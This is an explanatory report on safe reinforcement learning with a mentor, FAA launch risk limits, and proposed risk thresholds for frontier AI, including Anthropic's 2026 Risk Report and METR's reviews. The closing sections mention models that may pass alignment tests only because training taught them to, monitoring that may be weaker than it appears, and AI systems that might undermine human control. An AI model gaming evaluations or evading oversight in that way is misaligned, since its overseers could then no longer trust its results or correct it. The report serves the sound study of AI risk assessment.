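| Steps, T | Risk per step of 1/√T | Chance of survival | Risk per step of 1/T^1.5 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2 in 10⁴⁴ | 1 in a million | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 3 in 10⁴³⁵ | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

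By the usual standard, the first agent is learning well, because its average risk falls tenfold from each row to the next. But its total risk, summed over all steps, rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, while the second agent's falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001. A risk of exactly 1/T per step is the borderline case, with a total of 1 and a survival chance of about 37% over any long horizon. Plaut and colleagues therefore require "subconstant" regret, meaning that the total approaches zero.

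This means that an agent preparing for a longer task has to be more careful from the start, so that its total risk is smaller than that of an agent preparing for a shorter task. It doesn't mean that an agent's total risk falls during a task, which is impossible if the mentor is perfectly safe.

### Why a mentor is not enough

Plaut and colleagues first prove that the goal is unreachable in general. If the share of steps at which an agent asks for help approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning there are tasks that the mentor is certain to survive but the agent is almost certain to fail. This holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of inputs in advance.

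The proof builds such a task by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into many equal sections and drawing inputs from it at random. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is slightly risky, with the greatest risk at the middle of the section and none at its edges. An answer from the mentor shows which action is safe in one section but reveals nothing about the rest.

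The number of sections has to be much larger than the number of questions, so that the agent has to guess in most sections. It also has to be much smaller than the number of steps, because local generalization limits how steeply the risk can change, and in a narrow section the risk can't rise far before it has to fall again. With as many sections as steps and L = 1, even an agent that was always wrong would survive at least 61% of the time. The proof sets the number of sections to √(questions × steps), the geometric mean of the two limits.

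Suppose, for example, that an agent takes 10 billion steps and can ask a million questions, with L = 1. The steps are divided into 100 million sections, and the agent can ask about at most 1% of them. In the rest, it picks the wrong action about half the time. That makes nearly 5 billion wrong actions, each with an average risk of 2.5 in a billion. These risks add up to about 12.4, so the agent's probability of surviving is about 4 in a million.

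### The algorithm

The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm instead assumes that this policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It keeps a weight on each candidate policy from the class, or from a finite set that approximates it, and works as follows:

1. At randomly chosen steps, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
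2. At other steps, it draws a candidate at random according to the weights and looks at the action that candidate proposes.
3. If its records contain a similar input for which the mentor chose the same action, it takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and records the answer.

The agent sets the weights with a version of Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, which limits how often it proposes something the mentor would not do. The check in step 3 limits the harm when that happens. Suppose a candidate proposes that the delivery robot cross a forklift lane when the mentor would wait. The robot crosses only if the mentor chose to cross in a very similar situation. In that case, local generalization implies that crossing is almost as safe as waiting.

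The regret is therefore at most the number of mistakes times the largest possible cost of one. If n numbers describe each input, D is the largest distance between two inputs and d measures the complexity of the policy class, the bounds for a choice between two actions are:

expected regret = O((dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T)

expected questions = O(T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) × log T + Dⁿ))

The quantity σ describes how predictable the inputs are, as explained below. With more than two actions, both bounds grow in proportion to the number of actions.

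When one number describes each input, the bounds are fairly encouraging. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the agent can make 100 mistakes in a task of a million steps. Each adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, for a total of 1%, and the agent asks for help at 10% of steps. In a task of a trillion steps, it can make 10,000 mistakes, but each adds a risk of only 1 in 100 million, so the total falls to 0.01%, and it asks for help at 1% of steps. The agent can make more mistakes in the longer task and still be safer because it reuses the mentor's earlier advice only when the new input is much closer to the old one.

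#### Which policies are simple enough

The theorem covers two cases. In the harder one, an adversary chooses every input and can react to what the agent has done. The policy class then needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes such an adversary can force on the best possible learner. In the easier case, inputs are partly random, and no region is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if inputs were spread evenly. A finite VC dimension is then enough. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. Ordinary online learning succeeds under the same conditions, so Plaut and colleagues conclude that a class learnable without catastrophic risk is also learnable with it, if the agent can ask for help.

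Some classes are easier to learn here than in the ordinary setting. One example is the class of policies that brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance. An adversary can keep choosing distances between the longest one at which the mentor is known to brake and the shortest one at which it is known to drive on, so a learner may never stop making mistakes. But under local generalization, these mistakes do less and less harm as the gap narrows.

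Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm for such one-dimensional policies, with explicit constants. If the distances span a range of 1 and L = 1, an agent in a million-step task can keep its regret to at most 0.04 by asking 50,000 questions. In a 100-million-step task, it can keep it to at most 0.01 by asking a million questions (1% of steps).

### The same bound for the sum

The algorithm also satisfies the same bound when regret is the difference between sums of payoffs instead of products. This is surprising at first, because a sum seems to suit ordinary losses and a product seems to suit survival. The reason is an inequality that holds whenever the mentor's payoff at each step is at least as high as the agent's:

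difference between the products ≤ difference between the sums

For a perfectly safe mentor and an agent with risk pₜ at step t, this becomes:

1 − ∏(1 − pₜ) ≤ Σ pₜ

Boole's inequality again implies that the failure probability is at most the total risk, so driving the total risk to zero also drives the failure probability to zero.

The two measures can still rank agents in opposite order, as they did for the delivery robot's two routes, but this matters only when the total risk is large. If the total risk is 0.01, the failure probability must be between 0.995% and 1%, so an agent that is safe by one measure is about as safe by the other.

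Choosing between a total and an average matters far more than choosing between a sum and a product. Plaut and colleagues point to earlier work on the geometric mean of payoffs, which is the T-th root of their product. This objective also multiplies payoffs, but its guarantee is only that the average chance of catastrophe per step goes to zero. Even with a geometric mean of 0.99, the agent in the table has a survival chance of 2 in 10⁴⁴ over 10,000 steps.

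### When irreversible damage adds up

The sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025), gives the sum its own interpretation, as the "total amount of irreversible damage". The product suits a catastrophe that ends everything, but an agent can keep running after some permanent losses. If a robot that scans old documents sometimes ruins one, each loss is irreversible, but the sum is the better measure because the second ruined document matters as much as the first.

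The sequel also fixes a weakness in the first paper's definition of regret, which compares the agent with the mentor on the inputs the agent encounters. If the agent drives into a lane where even the mentor would probably crash, the agent looks no worse than the mentor from then on. In the sequel's main theorem, the agent and the mentor start in the same state and each follows its own path, and the comparison is between their total rewards.

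Its basic example is the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 at every later step, and the other leads to Hell, where the reward is always 0. The agent can't leave either one, and without outside information it can only guess which action to take. If the mentor chooses Heaven and the agent has a 1% chance of choosing Hell, the agent's expected regret is about 1% of all the reward available, however long the task lasts. Average regret can therefore approach zero only if the chance of an early, permanent mistake also approaches zero.

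#### Three reductions

The proof converts a learner for an easy problem into one for a harder problem, three times:

1. An ordinary learner sees the correct answer after every step. The first reduction lets it see the answer only at randomly chosen steps, at the price of more mistakes.
2. The second adds the check for similar inputs, which limits the cost of each mistake. The resulting agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor.
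3. The third shows that the same agent, with no changes, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in an environment with irreversible changes.

The last reduction depends on the fact that the agent never observes its payoffs. Its behaviour can't depend on them, so the safety bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore let the payoffs stand for the chances of moving into particular states. If the agent's total regret in the sum version is at most R, its chance of being in any given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most R at every step. That costs at most R in reward per step, or TR over the task. Choosing worse actions than the mentor in the same states adds at most another R, so:

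regret in reward ≤ (T + 1) × R

If R approaches zero as T grows, the average regret in reward does too. When n numbers describe each state, both fall roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)).

The converse doesn't hold, because a guarantee about reward alone can allow an agent that always fails. In a task of a million steps, an agent that is certain to destroy itself 1,000 steps before the end loses at most 0.1% of the available reward. If the number of steps left at that point grows only as √T, where T is the length of the task, the agent's average regret approaches zero even though it always destroys itself. The delivery robot could similarly meet its cost budget by postponing its falls. The sequel's agent is safe because it also satisfies the bound on total risk.

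### How safe and how available the mentor must be

All these guarantees only compare the agent with the mentor. Even a mentor with a tiny, constant risk of failure at each step is almost certain to fail over a long enough task, and the agent's regret could then be close to zero simply because both fail. Plaut and colleagues accept this and argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

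The version that Plaut and colleagues published in 2025 partly addresses the problem of a weak mentor by defining regret as the difference between the logarithms of the two products. If the mentor survives with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the agent with a probability of 1 in a million, the plain difference is less than 0.001, while the difference in logarithms is 6.9. The new definition shows that the agent is far worse than the mentor, but it doesn't make the mentor safe.

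Local generalization is a strong assumption too. Suppose a robot stands at the edge of a drop, where the mentor would stop, but the mentor's last advice, given for a point 1 centimetre further back, was to move forward. Following that advice at the edge is fatal, so L must be at least 100 per metre, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to L. The sequel suggests that a better description of the situation could treat such points as far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description, but it needs a perfect way to tell how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

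The number of input dimensions is probably the greatest practical obstacle. The agent has to ask about inputs all over the space, and a ten-dimensional space holds a vast number of dissimilar ones. If ten numbers describe each input, the first paper's bound on questions, ignoring constants, falls to 10% of steps only after 10⁴² steps. The sequel reduces this to 10²² steps, still far more than any real task would allow. It suggests that an initial set of recorded examples could reduce the need for questions, and says that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

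A mentor may also be unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option to do nothing, which always earns zero. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that acting is beneficial for one familiar kind of input, and that rewards change gradually as inputs become less familiar.

They prove that caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts at the first step can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough. They also prove that caution isn't always enough, because if every input is very unfamiliar, the agent can't safely find out whether acting is worthwhile, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret approaches zero.

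Between these extremes, their cautious algorithm achieves vanishing average regret when inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. This is the weaker of the two standards, because total regret may still grow. The method also depends on inaction being safe, which is true for a parked robot but not for a fast-moving car.

### Pessimism about new events

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also give their agent a mentor, but they limit the failure probability directly and without a horizon. Their agent weights many possible models of the world by plausibility. It selects models, starting with the most plausible, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β, such as 95%, and then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. It asks the mentor for help when the mentor's policy looks sufficiently better than its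 own, or when every policy has a worst-case reward of zero.

Let E be any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. Among the models is one that matches the real world exactly until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. While E has not happened, no observation can count against this model without also counting against the true one. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps taking the model seriously and avoids causing E. With w_E as the model's initial weight, the guarantee is:

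P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w_E

The probability covers the agent's entire lifetime. The designer doesn't have to describe E, or even think of it, as long as a program could recognise it within certain limits on time and memory. But β may have to be extremely high. If w_E is one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 99.999999%, and a β of 95% guarantees nothing. A designer who hasn't thought of E can't calculate w_E.

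The theorem concerns only the first occurrence of E. If the mentor causes E once, the agent may then repeat it any number of times under the theorem. This doesn't matter if E ends everything, but it does if each occurrence adds damage, such as by ruining another document.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help approaches zero, but they don't show how quickly. Plaut and colleagues do give rates, and they avoid reasoning over all possible worlds, which is intractable unless the set of models is very simple. But their results require local generalization and a known class of policies.

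*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the pessimistic agent and adds a rate at which it catches up with its best mentor. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible. Once it expects high rewards, it could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below.

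If L is large enough, the agent never causes a given event before a mentor does, so its failure probability for first occurrences is zero. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. A larger L also protects against early repetitions, and at 1,000 times the required value, at least the first 36 occurrences have to come from mentors.

This caution applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent can't be the first to achieve something beneficial that its mentors never would. Its ideal predictor also can't be computed exactly, and *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) examines what happens when a learned predictor replaces it. If the two can differ by up to 0.01 in the probability they assign to any set of outcomes, and L is 1,000, the predicted value can be wrong by about 10. The threshold for calling the mentor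 is −1, so an error of that size could stop the agent from asking for help when it should.

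## Rocket launch licences and proposed limits on AI risk

Most of the methods so far limit one quantity, but the US safety rule for commercial rocket launches, 14 CFR 450.101, limits several at once. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses the launches, decided that limiting both expected casualties and each person's risk was not enough. The FAA (2026) announced in March that all of its launch and reentry licensing now comes under Part 450, the regulation that contains this rule.

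### What the rule limits

A casualty is anyone who suffers a serious injury or dies. The government's online text, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, has three main limits that protect the general public:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Expected casualties among the public | 0.0001 per launch |
| Probability that any given person becomes a casualty | 1 in a million per launch |
| Expected casualties, assuming a particular failure happens | 0.001 for each foreseeable kind of failure, in any significant period of flight |

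The operator may launch only if it meets the first two. Meeting the third is one of several ways to satisfy a separate requirement to protect people from high-consequence events.

People with essential duties at the launch site but no part in the launch may bear more risk, up to 0.0002 expected casualties in total and a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty for each person. For equipment, the rule limits only probabilities. The chance that a launch disables an asset essential to the national interest must be at most one in 1,000, or one in 10,000 for a critical payload. In its proposal for the rule, the FAA (2019) gave NASA's Curiosity rover as an example of a payload that might need this protection.

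The rule also sets the period the limits cover, which for an orbital launch runs from liftoff until the vehicle reaches orbit. The return to Earth has separate limits of the same size, so a spacecraft that launches and returns is allowed twice the expected casualties of a launch alone. The limits don't restrict the total over a year. If 200 launches each had 0.0001 expected casualties, the expected total would be 0.02, and the chance of at least one casualty could be as high as about 2%.

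The first two limits are closely related. The expected number of casualties is the sum of every person's probability of becoming a casualty, so 100 people at the individual limit would reach the collective limit. By Boole's inequality, the collective limit also limits the failure probability, here the probability that a launch causes any casualty, to at most one in 10,000, although the rule doesn't state this.

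### Two launches with the same expected casualties

Consider two launches, each of which can harm the public in only one way:

| | Launch A | Launch B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Casualties if it happens | 100 | 1 |
| Expected casualties | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Launches A and B have the same expected number of casualties. That number is a sum of irreversible losses, like the ruined documents in the previous section, whether or not the losses happen together. Failure probability doesn't depend on how many people a failure injures. It is 100 times as high for launch B, so a limit of one in 100,000 would allow launch A and forbid launch B, even though only launch A can injure 100 people.

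Both launches just meet the rule's collective limit. Launch A also meets the individual limit, because nobody's risk can be higher than the one-in-a-million chance that the accident happens. Launch B meets it only if the risk is spread over enough people. If 100 people are equally likely to be the casualty, each has a risk of one in a million. If the casualty would always be the same person, such as a farmer living under the flight path, that person's risk is 100 times the limit.

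The individual limit therefore stops an operator from concentrating the risk on one person. The FAA added a third limit because neither of the first two stops an operator from concentrating the harm in one accident. Virgin Galactic and an industry group had argued that the collective limit was enough to decide when a rocket needs a flight safety system, which ends a failing flight by shutting down the engines or destroying the vehicle. In the final rule, the FAA (2020) replied that the two existing measures were "inherently inadequate" for this purpose. Both permit an accident that is unlikely enough, however many people it would hurt.

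The third measure, conditional expected casualties, is the number of casualties expected if the failure happens. For launch A it is 100, which is 100,000 times the limit. Launch B might pass. If its engine fails one time in ten, and one in 1,000 of those failures injures one person, the conditional figure is 0.001, exactly the limit.

The FAA explains how the measures fit together. Each kind of failure, at each time in the flight, contributes to the total:

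expected casualties = probability of the failure × conditional expected casualties

This resembles the identity for E[N] at the start of the report, except that it conditions on a rocket failure instead of a violation. Most rocket failures injure nobody, so a limit as low as 0.001 makes sense.

If a rocket can fail in only one way, the formula implies that the collective limit allows 0.0001/p casualties per failure, where p is the probability of failure. That is 0.0003 for a new rocket that fails 30% of the time, 0.01 for one that fails 1% of the time, and 100 for one that fails once in a million flights. The third limit, the conditional one, is stricter than the collective limit once the failure rate drops below 10%. Without it, a more reliable rocket could fly over more people.

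### How the conditional limit works in practice

An operator whose rocket exceeds the conditional limit can still launch it by using a flight safety system or by showing that the vehicle is reliable enough for the FAA to accept. The greater the possible harm, the more reliable the safety system must be. Under the 2019 proposal, the system had to work 99.9% of the time if a failure would cause at least 0.01 expected casualties, and 97.5% of the time if it would cause between 0.001 and 0.01. The operator had to show either figure with 95% confidence.

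The threshold of 0.01 is based on the principle that a rocket should be no more dangerous to people below than a plane passing overhead. According to the FAA, fatal US civil aviation accidents between 1984 and 2013 caused an average of 0.06 casualties on the ground. The lower threshold, 0.001, is ten times stricter.

Airliners would far exceed the conditional limit. In *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort*, Wilde (2019) reports that a fatal airline accident killed an average of 0.91 people on the ground. People accept flights over cities because there were only about three airline accidents in every ten million departures. By contrast, Wilde, who works for the FAA, estimates that even the most reliable expendable rockets fail about 1% of the time, and new rockets from experienced manufacturers about 30%.

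He also gives a practical reason to look at consequences separately. The probability of failure is usually the most uncertain number in a launch risk analysis, and a conditional analysis mostly avoids using it. But somebody has to choose which failures to assume. The rule covers "reasonably foreseeable" ones, so the conditional limit doesn't apply to a kind of accident that nobody thought of.

Companies objected to the new measure. Rocket Lab said it would be "nearly impossible" for any orbital rocket to meet the thresholds. An FAA-sponsored study of more than a dozen missions found that no licensed vehicle launching from a federal site would have to add or remove a safety system. One reentry was well above 0.01 and would need either changes or a waiver. Several companies wanted to move the numbers into guidance. The FAA considered a standard written in words but rejected it because it would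 not be clear enough to protect the public consistently.

### The Columbia accident

When the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up over Texas in 2003, debris fell across a wide area but injured nobody on the ground. The investigators commissioned a study to find out whether this was luck. They reported the probability of at least one casualty, which they thought people would understand more easily than an expected number. Wilde gives both, assuming the break-up happened where and when it did:

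| Share of the shuttle's weight reaching the ground | Expected casualties | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 38% (the debris recovered) | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The values in the two columns are close because the area was thinly populated and a second casualty was unlikely. They differ by almost exactly the amount expected if casualties were independent.

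If the shuttle had come down one orbit later, the debris could have fallen on Houston. The probability of at least one casualty would then have been between 0.89 and 0.98, depending on how much debris survived. If casualties were again independent, the expected number would have been between about 2.2 and 3.9. The expected number nearly doubles over this range, while the probability rises by only about a tenth because it is already close to 1.

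Wilde recommends looking at the whole risk profile, which gives the probability of K or more casualties for every K. Both of the report's targets can be read from it:

E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) + P(N ≥ 2) + P(N ≥ 3) + …

The failure probability is the first term and the expected count is the sum. For launch A, the first 100 terms are all one in a million. For launch B, the first term is one in 10,000 and the rest are zero. A regulator that cared most about large accidents could set a separate limit for each term, with stricter limits on the later terms.

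### Thresholds for advanced AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how other industries set such limits and whether AI companies should do the same. It distinguishes three kinds of threshold. A risk threshold limits the probability of a given harm, as the launch rule does. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and a compute threshold concerns the amount of computation used to train it. Companies that had defined when a system was too risky to release had used capability thresholds.

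Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle because they refer directly to the harm that people want to avoid. One such threshold would cap how much a model may raise the probability that criminals cause a given amount of damage. This cap limits a probability, and it means little without a specified time period, as with the language model deployments discussed earlier. Because risk estimates are too unreliable to decide such cases directly, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on capability.

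#### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains both kinds of judgement. For automated AI research, the company's policy has a capability threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the pace before AI assistance. For misalignment, the report estimates expected harm. It breaks the harm down much as the FAA does:

expected harm = probability that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × probability that safeguards don't stop it

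Anthropic rates these factors in words. It has already seen some misalignment in its models and considers the expected harm from that misalignment low. It considers unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive "very unlikely", but if such misalignment exists, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The low overall rating therefore depends heavily on the probability of such misalignment being tiny. The FAA refused to rely on this kind of argument alone, because a small enough probability makes the expected harm look acceptable however large the accident.

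Using words instead of numbers also makes the product hard to check. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people and safeguards would stop it half the time. If "very unlikely" means 1%, the expected number of deaths is 5,000. If it means one in a million, the expected number is 0.5.

The ratings apply to models that existed by 15 July 2026, but that date doesn't set a horizon the way reaching orbit does for a rocket. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for misalignment changed from "very low" in the previous report to "low".

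For a rating to act as a limit, exceeding it must also have consequences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the latest version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Calvin also objected that a draft federal bill from the company would make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. By contrast, the launch rule requires the operator to show that the flight is safe enough before liftoff.

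#### METR's reviews

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's claims several times. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

The October review concerned misalignment. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

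The doubt about detection matters most. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If the company's methods would produce a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, that rating should lower the reader's estimate only to about 16%.

Capability thresholds are easier to assess but can still be disputed. METR drew on extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

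Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Models may score well on alignment tests because training taught them to pass those tests. Companies' claims are also too imprecise for an outsider to verify or disprove, so Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence.

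Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic's rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. Their reasoning is closer to the FAA's conditional measure than to a failure probability, because if a misaligned model could not do much damage, nobody needs to know exactly how likely misalignment is. But each new model may be able to do more damage than the last, while a rocket's possible damage stays roughly the same from one flight to the next. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems that improve their own successors might suddenly become far more capable.
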